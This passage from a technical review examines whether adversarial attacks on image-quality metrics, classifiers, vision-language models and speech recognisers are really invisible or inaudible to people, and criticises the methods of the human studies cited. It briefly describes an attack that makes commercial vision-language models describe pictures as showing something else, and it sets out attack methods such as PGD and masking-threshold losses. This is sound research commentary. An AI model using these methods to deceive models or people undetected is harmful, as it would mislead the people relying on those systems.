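No single constraint allowed the strongest unnoticed attack on every model. LPIPS did best on average, at 0.32, but twelve pictures were too few to separate it from SSIM (0.34) and DISTS (0.37). L∞ averaged 0.54 and was the weakest for three of the four models. This suggests that the other three metrics were better at steering changes to places where people didn't notice them. Part of the gap may come from the optimiser, which took a different kind of step for L∞.

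This result depended on the viewers. In one demonstration, an attack on BRISQUE with an L∞ limit of 8 levels left obvious speckle around the edges in the picture. In the final pictures that the viewers approved, nearly all the pixel changes were below 4 levels.

The test of invisibility was still fairly lenient. A version could pass with up to a quarter of the answers being "different", and Zhang, Li and colleagues don't describe showing viewers identical pairs to measure how often they reported a difference that wasn't there. Keeping the most effective version that passed also favours versions that passed by luck. If each viewer judged each version once, a change that 40% of people would report had about a 9% chance of passing, with three or fewer reports from fifteen viewers.

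Images made to fool one model mostly failed to fool the others, whose correlations stayed between 0.61 and 0.98. So the models had different weaknesses, which is consistent with the optimiser exploiting errors specific to the model it targeted.

### Reversing a ranking

In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) attacked full-reference metrics using the triplets (an original image and two distorted versions) that Zhang, Isola and colleagues had collected for LPIPS. They kept the 12,227 triplets in which all five judges had picked the same distorted version as closer to the original. They then changed that version slightly, step by step, until the metric scored it as further from the original than the other one.

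Triplets make it possible to compare metrics that use different scales. A rise of 0.1 in LPIPS can't be compared with a fall of 0.1 in SSIM, but a reversed ranking means the same thing for every metric. The people's preference was unanimous, so a faint change is unlikely to alter it.

The main attack was PGD, with 30 small steps that could move a pixel value by at most 3.8 levels out of 255. Another attack changed a single pixel. The table shows how often each metric agreed with the judges before the attack, and how many of those correct rankings each attack reversed.

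| Metric | Agreed with judges | Reversed by PGD | Reversed by one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 79.7% | 24% | 43% |
| SSIM | 80.8% | 54% | 18% |
| WaDIQaM-FR | 83.3% | nearly 100% | 31% |
| LPIPS (VGG) | 89.8% | 88% | 66% |
| DISTS | 91.3% | 21% | 67% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | 92.4% | 78% | 82% |

LPIPS agreed with people much more often than SSIM did, but PGD also reversed LPIPS's correct rankings more often than SSIM's. DISTS shows that a metric can agree with people more often without being more vulnerable to PGD, although changing a single pixel was enough to reverse two thirds of its rankings.

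L2's figure is low because adding a change to a picture can't move its L2 distance from the original by more than the L2 norm of the change. A faint attack can therefore reverse only rankings that were nearly tied. Learned metrics such as LPIPS have no comparably tight guarantee, so a small change in pixels can produce a large change in the score. But the L2 guarantee applies only to pixel distance, so it doesn't show whether people see the change.

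Reversal rates also depend heavily on how close the two distorted pictures were before the attack. Ghildyal and Liu repeated the PGD attack on two other collections at 256 by 256 pixels. On PieAPP, where they kept only pairs with a preference above 85% for one picture, the attack reversed 6% of L2's correct rankings, 37% of SSIM's, 73% of LPIPS's and 4% of DISTS's. On CLIC, a set from an image-compression contest, it reversed 99.5% for L2, 100% for both SSIM and LPIPS, and 87% for DISTS.

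The researchers tested newer metrics in a different way. They attacked LPIPS and ran the other metrics on the resulting pictures, of which they kept 2,726. The strongest version of the attack moved pixels by small distances and then added PGD noise. It reversed 39% of PIM's correct rankings, 33% of E-LPIPS's, 26% of SSIM's and 21% of SwinIQA's. PIM is trained on neighbouring video frames, E-LPIPS averages LPIPS over many random transformations of the images, and SwinIQA uses a more recent type of network.

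A metric that withstands an attack built against another metric can still fail when attacked directly. The transferred attack in this test reversed only 11% of WaDIQaM-FR's correct rankings, but a direct PGD attack reversed nearly all of them. For ST-LPIPS, a version of LPIPS designed to tolerate small shifts, the transferred attack reversed 13%. Direct attacks reversed 48% of its correct rankings on the PieAPP dataset and all of them on CLIC at the same resolution.

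Ghildyal and Liu call their changes imperceptible, but they did not test this with viewers. They computed the root-mean-square change and looked at the pictures themselves, and they chose the limit of 30 steps in the same way. The change averaged between 0.7 and 2.6 levels for successful PGD attacks on rankings the metric had right. For the borrowed attack, they discarded pictures with a root-mean-square change above 3 levels after the pixel-moving stage, then removed more by eye. The check therefore relied partly on L2, a measure that had already proved inadequate in the viewing studies.

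The changes from PGD were probably hard to see in most cases, though at an L∞ limit of 4 levels, viewers in the preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues still chose the original 63% of the time. It is less clear that the single-pixel changes were hard to see. In one published example, the root-mean-square change is 1.38 levels, which in a patch of 64 by 64 pixels means shifting all three colour values of one pixel by about 88 levels. That could be easy to spot on a smooth background. Even so, the metrics were wrong, because one odd pixel shouldn't outweigh a distortion that five out of five people considered worse.

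These attacks all produce large scores for small changes. In an appendix, the researchers did the opposite by altering the version that people had judged less similar until LPIPS scored it as the closer one. This worked for 59.9% of the rankings that LPIPS had right, with an average change of about 1.3 levels. The picture presumably looked as damaged as before, but its LPIPS distance fell. An attacker needs this kind of error, but the experiment shows only that the distance can fall below that of another distorted picture, not that a plainly visible change can score near 0.

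### Training a metric to resist attack

Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues (2023), in *R-LPIPS*, tried to make LPIPS robust through adversarial training, the usual defence for classifiers. They fitted the channel weights to the same human choices as the original LPIPS, but at every training step they altered one of the two distorted patches to make the prediction as wrong as possible. They left the underlying AlexNet classifier unchanged.

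R-LPIPS, which was trained on attacks with an L∞ limit, agreed with people almost as well as the original LPIPS on unattacked patches. Averaged over the six groups of distortions in the test set, it scored 69.2%, compared with 69.8% for LPIPS. Most of the loss came from traditional distortions such as noise and blur, where the score fell from 74.6% to 70.9%. The gain under attack was also modest. When PGD altered one of the patches within a limit of 8/255, LPIPS averaged 59.9% and R-LPIPS 62.4%, so the new weights recovered about a quarter of the drop caused by the attack.

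Ghazanfari and colleagues also altered the ImageNet-100 test photographs to push LPIPS as high as possible within an L∞ limit of 0.05. Nearly all the altered photographs scored above 0.5 on LPIPS, which the researchers treat as the point where people notice a change, but they scored very low on R-LPIPS. The researchers conclude that the attack distorts LPIPS and that the R-LPIPS values are correct.

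That conclusion requires evidence from viewers, and the study had none. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 0.05 is nearly 13 levels on the 0–255 scale. Viewers in the preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues picked out the original 82% of the time when the limit was only 8 levels. Many of these changes may therefore be visible, in which case the high LPIPS values are partly correct and the low R-LPIPS values are the more dangerous mistake. The figure of 0.5 is also questionable because it comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose version of LPIPS has a different scale.

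An R-LPIPS value of 0.5 also need not represent the same amount of change as an LPIPS value of 0.5. If all the channel weights shrank in training, the small network that predicts people's choices from the distances could compensate. This affects the researchers' claim that R-LPIPS leads to stronger attacks. LPA left a perceptually trained CIFAR10 classifier with 9.8% accuracy when LPIPS was limited to 0.5, and with 0.2% when R-LPIPS was limited to 0.5. The second attack may have been stronger only because its limit allowed larger changes.

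Whether making a metric more robust to attack reduces its agreement with people seems to depend on what people are asked. Attack-resistant training improved CLIP's agreement with people on which distorted patch is closer to the original. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* reports the same for DINO, a network trained on images without labels, but leaves open why. The preprint by Laidlaw and colleagues suggested the opposite for whether people notice faint changes.

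Researchers are still proposing quality metrics meant to withstand attack, such as *BiRQA* (2026). Others report many scores at once. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine for its altered pictures, including PSNR, LPIPS and DISTS, because quality scores can disagree about adversarial images and optimisers can attack the scores themselves. The transfer results partly support this approach, since pictures that reversed an LPIPS ranking left most of the other metrics' correct rankings intact. But an attacker can optimise against several metrics together, and without a known threshold of visibility, nine scores still don't show whether people notice the change.

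### Computing the most and least visible changes

Testing a metric's most extreme predictions on viewers can measure both kinds of error together. In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) computed the small changes to a photograph that a model of vision predicts to be most and least noticeable, then measured how strong each change had to be before people could see it.

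The model turns a picture into a list of responses. A small change of length α in direction u moves the responses by about α‖Au‖, where A is the matrix of derivatives of the responses with respect to the pixels. Since ‖Au‖² equals uᵀAᵀAu, the directions with the largest and smallest effects are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, called the eigen-distortions. The predicted threshold for noticing a change along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is proportional to 1/√λ. If one eigenvalue is 400 times another, the predicted threshold is 20 times higher for the less visible change.

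The matrix AᵀA is too large to store, but a program can multiply it by an image without building the matrix. If the program starts with random noise and multiplies repeatedly, the result converges to the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue. Subtracting that eigenvalue from the matrix's diagonal and repeating the process gives the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

The viewing test used six photographs. Observers saw the original and the distorted picture for one second each, with a half-second blank between them, and chose the more distorted one. The threshold was the strength at which an observer chose correctly 75% of the time, estimated from 120 trials per distortion at varying strengths. Because observers had to pick one of the two pictures, their readiness to say "different" did not affect the result. A good model should produce a large ratio between the threshold for the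 change it predicts to be least visible and the threshold for the change it predicts to be most visible. Mean squared error predicts that all changes of equal size are equally visible.

Berardino and colleagues compared several models fitted to the human ratings in TID2008, an older relative of TID2013. On pictures held back from the fitting, a general-purpose neural network with 436,908 parameters had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the ratings. A weighted squared error over the layers of VGG reached 0.84, and a model of early vision with only 12 parameters reached 0.82. The early-vision model filters the picture for local contrast, then divides each response by the activity around it, which vision scientists call gain control.

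The early-vision model and the two networks had nearly equal correlations with the ratings in TID2008, but the early-vision model was much better than either network at predicting thresholds measured with 19 observers. Even a simplified version of it, whose correlation with the ratings was only 0.74, predicted the thresholds better than the network whose correlation was 0.86. This difference did not show up in the ratings because none of the distortions in TID2008 had been chosen to expose a particular model's errors.

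A separate experiment with ten observers tested single layers of VGG trained only to recognise objects. The changes that deeper layers predicted to be most visible were easier to see, but so, in general, were those they predicted to be least visible. An attack that people see easily would therefore pass the metric if it barely changed the network's activations. The mismatch arises partly because the deepest layer tested had fewer outputs than the picture had pixels, so some directions of change must have had no effect on it, to a first approximation.

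LPIPS also uses VGG or a similar network, but the result doesn't directly apply to it. LPIPS includes early layers and rescales the activations at each position, which resembles gain control and may help. The test also used only six photographs, and for each photograph and model it covered only two of hundreds of thousands of directions.

Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues (2024), in *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions*, extended the method to compare many models at once. They compute a pair of changes whose relative visibility the models disagree about most, then scale the two so that a given model predicts they will be equally visible. If the model is right, the two changes should look equally strong. For one version of the early-vision model, one change was obvious and the other invisible. The full model passed this check, but so did the simplest version, which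 has no gain control and had predicted thresholds worse than the others in 2017. The researchers judged these pictures by eye and measured no thresholds.

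## Judging altered images without the original

Most of the image studies so far gave viewers the original to compare with. Inspectors, such as moderators checking uploaded photographs, usually have only the altered picture and have to judge whether it is believable from what they know about how animals, streets and photographs look.

People who see only the altered image can miss a large change and notice a small one. If an attacker turns a red car blue, thousands of pixel values change greatly, and a full-reference metric that takes colour into account will report a large distance. Anyone comparing the two photographs would see the change at once, but blue cars are common, so somebody who sees only the altered photograph has no reason to doubt it. If an attack instead garbles the lettering on a shop sign that fills 1% of the picture, SSIM might fall to 0.3 there and stay at 1 elsewhere.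 The average would be 0.993, yet a glance at the sign may make a viewer suspicious.

Distance from the original doesn't measure how plausible an altered image looks. Turning the driver's face blue might even score better than turning the car blue, because the face covers fewer pixels.

### Six attacks without a pixel limit

Researchers call attacks like the recolouring unrestricted because these attacks set no Lp limit on the change. *SCOOTER* tested six of them on 346 people. Three of the attacks alter colour. SemAdv shifts a picture's hue and saturation, while cAdv and NCF recolour separate regions. The other three use diffusion models, image generators that build a picture by removing noise step by step. DiffAttack mostly alters edges in the background, AdvPP sharpens edges and deforms background details, and ACA effectively produces a new picture loosely based on the old one.

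The attacks started from 2,966 ImageNet photographs that the researchers had checked by hand for watermarks, filters and other signs of editing. Without this check, some of the "unaltered" photographs might already have been edited, and viewers could have been right to call them modified.

Participants came from Prolific. They had to read five colour-vision plates correctly, then pick the edited picture in at least five of six pairs. The researchers had made those edits by hand, without any attack. Those who passed rated 106 pictures one at a time, from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fifty were real photographs, 50 came from a single attack, and six were attention checks. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two or more of the checks. The remaining participants gave 34,600 ratings, half of them for real photographs.

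The six-pair test removes people who are poor at spotting edits, which could make the attacks look more visible than they would be to the public. In the cAdv experiment, the researchers also collected ratings from seven people who got only four pairs right. The published averages with and without these seven imply that they rated real photographs about 2.1 points above attacked ones, compared with 2.6 points for the 61 people who passed. This attack was therefore obvious to these seven too.

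Participants also knew they were looking for edits and could earn a place on a leaderboard by finding them. An inspector who expects ordinary photographs would probably notice fewer edits.

### Testing for equivalence

To support a claim of imperceptibility with these ratings, a researcher has to show that attacked pictures and real photographs are rated nearly the same. An ordinary significance test can't show this, because the result may be nonsignificant only because too few people took part. Suppose attacked pictures average 0.3 points below real ones, with a standard error of 0.25. The difference isn't significant (p = 0.23), but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.19 to 0.79, so the true gap could still be large.

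An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The researcher decides in advance how small a gap has to be before it can be ignored, then assumes that the true gap is larger and looks for evidence against that. *SCOOTER* sets the margin at 0.2 points in either direction. With Δ for the average rating of real photographs minus the average for attacked ones, the data must reject both

Δ < −0.2 and Δ > 0.2

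at the 5% level. This is the same as requiring the 90% confidence interval for Δ to lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The gap of 0.3 in the example fails. A gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.05 passes, because its interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, even though an ordinary test would call it significant.

| Attack | Fooled the classifier | Real photographs | Attacked pictures | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
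| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.92 | −1.06 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.92 | −1.67 | 2.59 |
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.03 | −1.69 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.00 | −1.39 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.59 | −0.52 | 1.11 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.72 | −1.16 | 1.87 |

All six attacks failed the test, and the gaps are large enough to show that people can see the changes. Even the smallest is more than five times the margin. Failure alone wouldn't show this, because an attack would also fail in a study with too few participants. A revised version of the paper adds a seventh attack, GA-DMI-FSA, rated by 50 more people. It fooled the classifier on only 3.6% of the photographs and still had a gap of 1.01. The p-value for rejecting Δ > 0.2 was 0.99985, so a test of the opposite hypothesis, Δ ≤ 0.2, would reject it with a p-value of about 0.00015.

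The researchers conclude that an attack's success rate doesn't correlate with how imperceptible it is. Across their seven attacks, however, higher success rates tended to go with wider gaps (Spearman correlation 0.82). Seven attacks are too few to establish a rule, but larger changes could plausibly fool a classifier more often and also be easier to see.

The ratings for real photographs serve as a false-alarm rate. They averaged about 0.9 overall, well below the maximum of 2, so people often doubted genuine pictures. In the AdvPP and ACA experiments, real photographs scored even lower, and participants spent about eight seconds on each picture instead of six or seven. Apparently the subtler edits made people suspicious of every picture. Readers could not tell from AdvPP's −0.52 alone how much of that suspicion was a response to the altered images themselves.

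The margin of 0.2 is harder to justify. The researchers drew 50 million random groups of 50 participants from each of the three colour experiments and measured how much the average rating of real photographs varied between groups. The widest range was 0.75 to 1.11, around an overall average of 0.92. The margin therefore reflects how much averages fluctuate between groups rather than how large a gap an inspector would notice. Even this fluctuation is probably underestimated, because the widest range came from the SemAdv experiment, and groups of 50 drawn from its 74 participants share most of their members. Averages can also hide conspicuous failures. If 5% of the ratings for attacked pictures moved from "definitely real" to "definitely modified" and the rest stayed the same, the average would fall by exactly 0.2.

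The study may also overstate how noticeable the attacks usually are. The classifier they had to fool had been trained to resist L∞ changes of up to 4 levels, which probably forced them to make larger alterations. The colours from cAdv and NCF were more prominent than in the sample pictures published with those attacks. The researchers argue that their results aren't specific to this classifier, because pictures that also fooled other classifiers were not consistently easier or harder to spot. But all of those pictures had been made to fool the robust classifier. Attacks made against an ordinary classifier might be subtler, and testing this would require new pictures and new ratings.

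### Computed scores and ratings of single pictures

None of the fifteen full-reference metrics in *SCOOTER* reliably tracked people's ratings, but the results varied by attack. For each attack, the table lists the metrics with the highest and lowest Spearman correlations with the average human ratings. A positive correlation means that the metric tended to rank images in the same order as people did. The number of ratings per image is calculated from the published totals.

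| Attack | Ratings per picture | Best metric | Worst metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | about 9 | TOPIQ, 0.459 | SSIM, 0.071 |
| cAdv | about 3 | PieAPP, 0.169 | VIF, −0.087 |
| NCF | fewer than 2 | PSNR, 0.149 | WaDIQaM, 0.029 |
| DiffAttack | about 2 | TOPIQ, 0.267 | CW-SSIM, 0.005 |
| AdvPP | about 10 | TOPIQ, 0.097 | CW-SSIM, −0.156 |
| ACA | about 2 | TOPIQ, 0.135 | CW-SSIM, 0.039 |

CW-SSIM is a version of SSIM that tolerates small shifts. PieAPP and WaDIQaM are learned metrics, and VIF estimates how much of the original's visual information remains. LPIPS and MAD were neither best nor worst for any attack.

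Some of these correlations would be low even for an excellent metric. NCF has fewer than two ratings per picture, which makes its human averages very noisy, and nearly all of those averages must lie close to the bottom of the scale. *How Real Is Real?* (Fazlija, Orlov and colleagues, 2024) describes an early design for the study that required at least 600 people per attack and ten ratings per picture, which would have suited this comparison much better.

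AdvPP avoids both problems. Each picture has about ten ratings, and their average is well above the bottom of the scale, yet the best of fifteen metrics reached only 0.097. This is the strongest evidence in the study that full-reference scores don't predict which altered pictures look edited. SSIM's result for SemAdv also matters, because those pictures have about nine ratings each and TOPIQ did far better on them. SemAdv changes colour, which many SSIM programs ignore.

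The participants judged plausibility, so these results don't show how well the metrics would predict what people notice with the original beside them.

*SCOOTER* also supports its case against computed scores by citing Stein and colleagues (2023), a paper on evaluating image generators. Many scores in that field compare a set of generated pictures with a set of real ones, so evidence against them doesn't necessarily apply to SSIM or LPIPS. *SCOOTER* tested a group of mostly set-level scores on the six attacks, and NCF scored best overall, although people found it the easiest to spot.

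They single out the Fréchet distance, which compares the average and spread of neural-network activations in the two sets. Lower is supposed to be better, and the distance was 147 for NCF and 1,865 for AdvPP. At least part of that difference is probably due to the number of pictures, because the Fréchet distance tends to be too high for small sets. The calculation used only successful attacks, about 2,735 for NCF and 241 for AdvPP.

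### GPT-4o as a first screen

A full study of one attack costs about £215, so the researchers tested whether GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that can interpret images, could do a first check. They adapted the participants' instructions for the model and asked it to rate one picture at a time on the same scale. Rating 2,966 pictures would cost about $4.90.

GPT-4o placed 95.8% of the real photographs on the "real" side of the scale. It placed 88.7% to 94.7% of the pictures from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack on the "modified" side, but only 61.4% of those from ACA and 29.5% of those from AdvPP. Its average rating for the AdvPP pictures was 0.50, compared with −0.52 from people.

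Much of that last disagreement comes from GPT-4o giving higher ratings in general. It gave real photographs an average of 1.81, while people in the AdvPP experiment gave them 0.59. The gap between the average ratings of real and attacked pictures was 1.31 for GPT-4o and 1.11 for people. Comparing GPT-4o's ratings of the two groups would have exposed AdvPP, even though most of the individual attacked pictures passed. A wide gap can spare researchers from testing an attack that people would easily spot, but an attack with a narrow gap would still need checking with viewers, and newer models may behave differently.

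### Relit faces

A change in lighting is another large alteration that can look natural. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use one in *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* to protect portraits from face-swapping software. Their method, AIR, relights the face with a neural network and adds faint noise, so that the software fails to pick up the person's identity. They asked 72 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how noticeable the artefacts were in altered and unaltered portraits.

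Ratings of 4 or 5, which indicate clear artefacts, made up 34.5% of the total for AIR, 61.1% for a competing method called CMUA and 74.1% for another called DA, compared with 7.4% for unaltered portraits. People therefore reported clear artefacts nearly five times as often with AIR as with unaltered portraits, so many evidently saw something wrong, although Lyu and colleagues conclude that AIR has minimal impact on image quality.

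The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of relighting. AIR's noise had an L∞ limit of 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, while the limit for the competing methods was 0.05, or about 13 levels. AIR may have looked better mainly because it added less noise. Ratings of portraits with only relighting, and of portraits with only noise at 0.02, would separate the two effects. Some raters may also have noticed odd lighting but not reported it when asked about artefacts, because they didn't think of it as one.

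Lyu and colleagues computed two scores that need no original. CLIP-IQA, which uses a network trained on images and text to judge quality, ranks the three methods in the same order as the viewers did. Total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, puts AIR first, as the viewers did, but gives CMUA a much worse score than DA (156.3 against 61.0), whereas the viewers found DA worse. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless report that both scores agree with the viewers.

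### Noise under a fixed limit

Two small viewing studies show how much the visibility of attacks can vary within the same L∞ limit. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) ran them in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* to test M-Attack-V2, which makes commercial AI models describe a picture as if it showed something else.

In one study, viewers labelled 25 attacked and 25 clean pictures as "perturbed" or "clean". The results are averages over ten groups of viewers.

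| L∞ limit | Attacked pictures called perturbed | Clean pictures called perturbed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 levels | 42% | 2% | 1.85 |
| 8 levels | 27.4% | 6.9% | 0.88 |

The d′ values are calculated from the published rates. Zhao and colleagues point out that viewers missed 58% of the attacked pictures at the higher limit, even though they had been told to look for changes. But these viewers had a false-alarm rate of only 2%, which means they were very reluctant to call a picture perturbed. By the standard formula, equally sensitive viewers who accepted 10% false alarms would catch about 72% of the attacked pictures. An inspector who can send doubtful pictures for a second check might well accept a 10% false-alarm rate.

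At 8 levels, people found the changes much harder to detect. Their d′ of 0.88 was above zero, so they could still tell attacked pictures from clean ones to some extent without seeing the originals.

The other study compared four attacks, all with a limit of 16 levels. Ten participants each saw 40 perturbed pictures, ten from each attack. Zhao and colleagues falsely told them that exactly half had been perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed.

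| Attack | Share of its pictures picked | Average L2 on the main test set |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 0.057 |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 0.060 |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 0.044 |
| M-Attack | 30% | 0.036 |

These percentages show how suspicious each attack's pictures looked compared with the others, not how often people detected them. Everyone had to choose 20 of the 40 pictures, so the four shares must add up to 200%, and each would be about 50% if all the attacks were invisible or if all were glaring. M-Attack's 30% means that people usually found other pictures in the set more suspicious. If fainter attacks had replaced AnyAttack and SSA-CWA, M-Attack's share would have risen without any change to its pictures.

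Zhao and colleagues also conclude that M-Attack-V2 is no more perceptible than M-Attack, despite its larger norms. A difference of 2 percentage points can't establish this among ten people whose individual results varied by 8 to 10 points around each average. Establishing it would require an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance.

The ranking still suggests that norms only partly predict which pictures people pick. All four attacks had the same L∞ limit, yet people picked AnyAttack's pictures nearly three times as often as M-Attack's. L2 explains part of this gap, since the two M-Attack versions have the smallest L2 values. But people picked SSA-CWA's pictures much less often than AnyAttack's, even though SSA-CWA has a slightly larger average L2.

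## Decibel limits and masking thresholds tested on listeners

Early attacks on speech recognisers used sound versions of the Lp norms. Their designers measured added noise in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 20 dB is a factor of ten in the size of the sound wave. The usual measure compares the largest sample in the noise v with the largest sample in the original recording x:

relative level = 20 × log₁₀(largest |vᵢ| / largest |xᵢ|).

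*On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples* (Vadillo and Santana, 2020) reports that earlier papers accepted any noise below −32 dB. At that level, the peak of the noise is about a fortieth of the peak of the recording. The noise in Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack, which could make a speech recogniser transcribe a recording as any chosen sentence, averaged −31 dB.

The other common measure is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares average power:

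SNR = 10 × log₁₀(power of x / power of v).

The relative level is the L∞ norm of the noise divided by that of the recording, so a higher value means more noise. SNR is the L2 norm of the recording divided by that of the noise, so it falls as the noise increases. Neither depends on when the noise occurs or at what frequency, so they don't measure how audible it is, even though both are given in decibels.

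### The same noise in a vowel and in a pause

Suppose a one-second recording contains half a second of a loud vowel and half a second of pause with faint room sound. Each sound has a constant amplitude: 4,000 units for the vowel, 20 for the room sound and 100 for the attacker's noise. The attacker adds the noise for half a second, during either the vowel or the pause.

| | Noise in the vowel | Noise in the pause |
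|---|---|---|
| Relative level for the whole file | −32 dB | −32 dB |
| SNR for the whole file | 32 dB | 32 dB |
| Noise compared with the sound at that moment | 32 dB weaker | 14 dB stronger |

Both files just reach the conventional limit. In one, the vowel may mask the noise completely, while in the other, the noise is five times the size of the only sound around it. Audibility also depends on frequency. A vowel has most of its energy at low and middle frequencies, so it can mask noise near those frequencies while a hiss of the same size at 6,000 Hz remains audible.

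One published justification for a level of about −30 dB is that it is roughly the difference between a person talking and the background sound of a quiet room, but this comparison supports the limit only while the person is talking.

Vadillo and Santana proposed measuring the vocal part of a recording separately from the background. They define the vocal part as a continuous stretch that holds about 95% of the recording's energy. They compute average levels as well as peaks. On the study's companion page of sound clips, *On the Human Evaluation of Audio Adversarial Examples*, one clip is at −25 dB by the conventional measure and −9 dB by their own. Another is at −32 dB and −7 dB. The second clip is therefore less distorted than the first by the conventional measure but more distorted by theirs.

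### Vadillo and Santana's listening test

The recordings in their study were one-second spoken commands such as "yes", "stop" and "left". The researchers first tailored noise to each recording, but it was so faint that they had no doubt it was imperceptible. They then used universal perturbations, which have to be louder because one fixed noise must fool the network on any recording of a given command.

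It still passed the conventional test easily. For every spoken command, the relative level averaged below −40 dB and was below −32 dB in about 90% or more of the recordings. Measured separately, the vocal parts also passed in almost all cases. In the background parts, however, the average noise level exceeded −32 dB in most recordings and −20 dB in about half.

Eighteen people each listened to twelve clips, some clean and some altered. For each one, they named the command and rated how natural the clip sounded, from 1 (clearly perturbed by an artificial sound) to 5 (clearly no artificial perturbation). They then did six ABX trials each. In each trial, they heard two versions of a recording, A and B, followed by X, a repeat of one of them, and said which one X was. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on average.

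The researchers grouped the recordings by average loudness, and each listener heard only one group.

| Loudness of the recording | Correct in ABX | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85% to 99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78% to 98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38% to 72% |

People could therefore easily hear noise that met the conventional limit, unless the recording was loud. The naturalness ratings show the same pattern. Listeners gave 86.9% of the altered quiet clips a score of 1 or 2, compared with 14.7% of the clean quiet clips, a d′ of about 2.2. Among the loud recordings, the altered clips got slightly more scores of 4 or 5 than the clean ones.

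The medium group is the best evidence against the −32 dB limit. A universal noise doesn't adapt to the recording, so its relative level is highest in quiet recordings, and many of the clips that failed the conventional test were probably quiet ones. Vadillo and Santana don't give the relative levels of the clips that people heard, so some of the noise that listeners noticed in the quiet group may have exceeded the limit. It is much less likely that most of the noise in the medium group did.

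The result for loud recordings is weaker than the researchers suggest. They conclude that people could not distinguish altered clips from clean ones, because 55.6% correct isn't significantly above 50%. But the confidence interval extends to 72%. If people either hear the difference or guess, 72% correct would mean they heard it in 44% of trials. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the 36 trials in each group came from only six people.

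A later version of the study by Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida (2022), with 36 listeners, reached the same overall conclusion, that the conventional measures are unreliable.

### Recognising the words despite the noise

Vadillo and Santana's participants named the command correctly about 94% of the time, and made more mistakes on clean clips (nine) than on altered ones (four). As in the picture-naming experiments, recognition accuracy is a poor measure of whether people notice the changes, since people could name the commands in quiet recordings and still find the noise obvious.

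Other speech studies relied more on whether listeners recognised the words. In *SirenAttack* (2019), workers on Mechanical Turk recognised 93.5% of the clean commands and 92.0% of the altered ones, and nobody heard an altered command as the one the attacker wanted. About half the participants still heard noise in the altered clips (38.5% found them a little noisy and another 10.5% found them noisy), though the researchers describe the attack as stealthy.

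Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, asked 25 people about each of six altered recordings. Participants said whether they heard anything abnormal, then whether they heard any words, and finally chose the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the recordings, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the three or so expected from guessing. This is good evidence that people couldn't make out the hidden command. Yakura and Sakuma also conclude that the recordings "sound like mere noise" and are almost unnoticeable, but noise can be loud even when people can't make out the message in it, and in one recording the perturbation was larger than the original sound.

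### How a masking threshold works

A masking model estimates how much noise the original sound can hide at each moment and frequency. Audio compression uses the same kind of model to discard sounds that listeners wouldn't hear. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019) compute this limit, called the masking threshold, in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*.

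1. **Spectrum.** Cut the recording into overlapping windows of 2,048 samples (0.128 seconds at their sampling rate) and measure the energy at each frequency in each window. This gives 1,025 narrow frequency bands, called bins. Shift the levels so that the loudest component counts as 96 dB, because a sound file doesn't record how loudly somebody will play it.
2. **Maskers.** Find the peaks in the spectrum that are loud enough to hear on their own. If several lie close together, keep only the strongest. "Close" means within half a Bark, a unit based on how finely the ear separates frequencies.
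3. **Spreading.** Around each masker, draw a curve with two slopes, falling away towards lower and higher frequencies. The curve estimates how loud another sound can be at each frequency before the masker stops hiding it.
4. **Threshold in quiet.** Add the level below which people can't hear a sound even in silence. It is high at very low and very high frequencies, where the ear is less sensitive.
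5. **Combined threshold.** Add up the contributions from all the maskers and the threshold in quiet to get one limit for every bin in every window.

A masking threshold correctly accounts for the difference between a loud vowel and a pause. The vowel's strong peaks raise the threshold around them, while a pause has few or no peaks, so the threshold there falls towards the hearing threshold in quiet.

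The attack doesn't strictly forbid noise above the threshold. It adds a penalty to the attacker's loss, which in this version measures how far the recogniser's output is from the target sentence:

total loss = recognition loss + α × average of max(noise level − threshold, 0).

The penalty is zero for noise anywhere below the masking threshold and grows with every decibel above it. The penalty's weight, α, starts small. The program raises α when the altered recording fools the recogniser, to make the attack quieter, and lowers it when the recording fails to do so.

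Qin and colleagues found it hard to make the attack work and satisfy the masking penalty together from the start. They first looked for a small perturbation that worked under an L∞ limit, then removed the limit and added the masking penalty. The final noise can therefore have more energy than the first perturbation, provided most of it is where the speech can mask it.

The averaging can also leave noticeable noise. A component 20 dB above the threshold in a single bin raises the average for its window by only 20 / 1,025, or about 0.02. If the recogniser produces the target sentence only when that component is present, the optimiser may keep it. A small final penalty therefore doesn't guarantee that all the noise is inaudible, even if the masking model is accurate.

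### Masked examples as digital files

Qin and colleagues tested the attack on recordings from audiobooks. They recruited 80 people on Mechanical Turk, asked them to wear headphones, and gave each person one of three 20-question tests. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked. The researchers excluded three people who failed questions with obvious answers.

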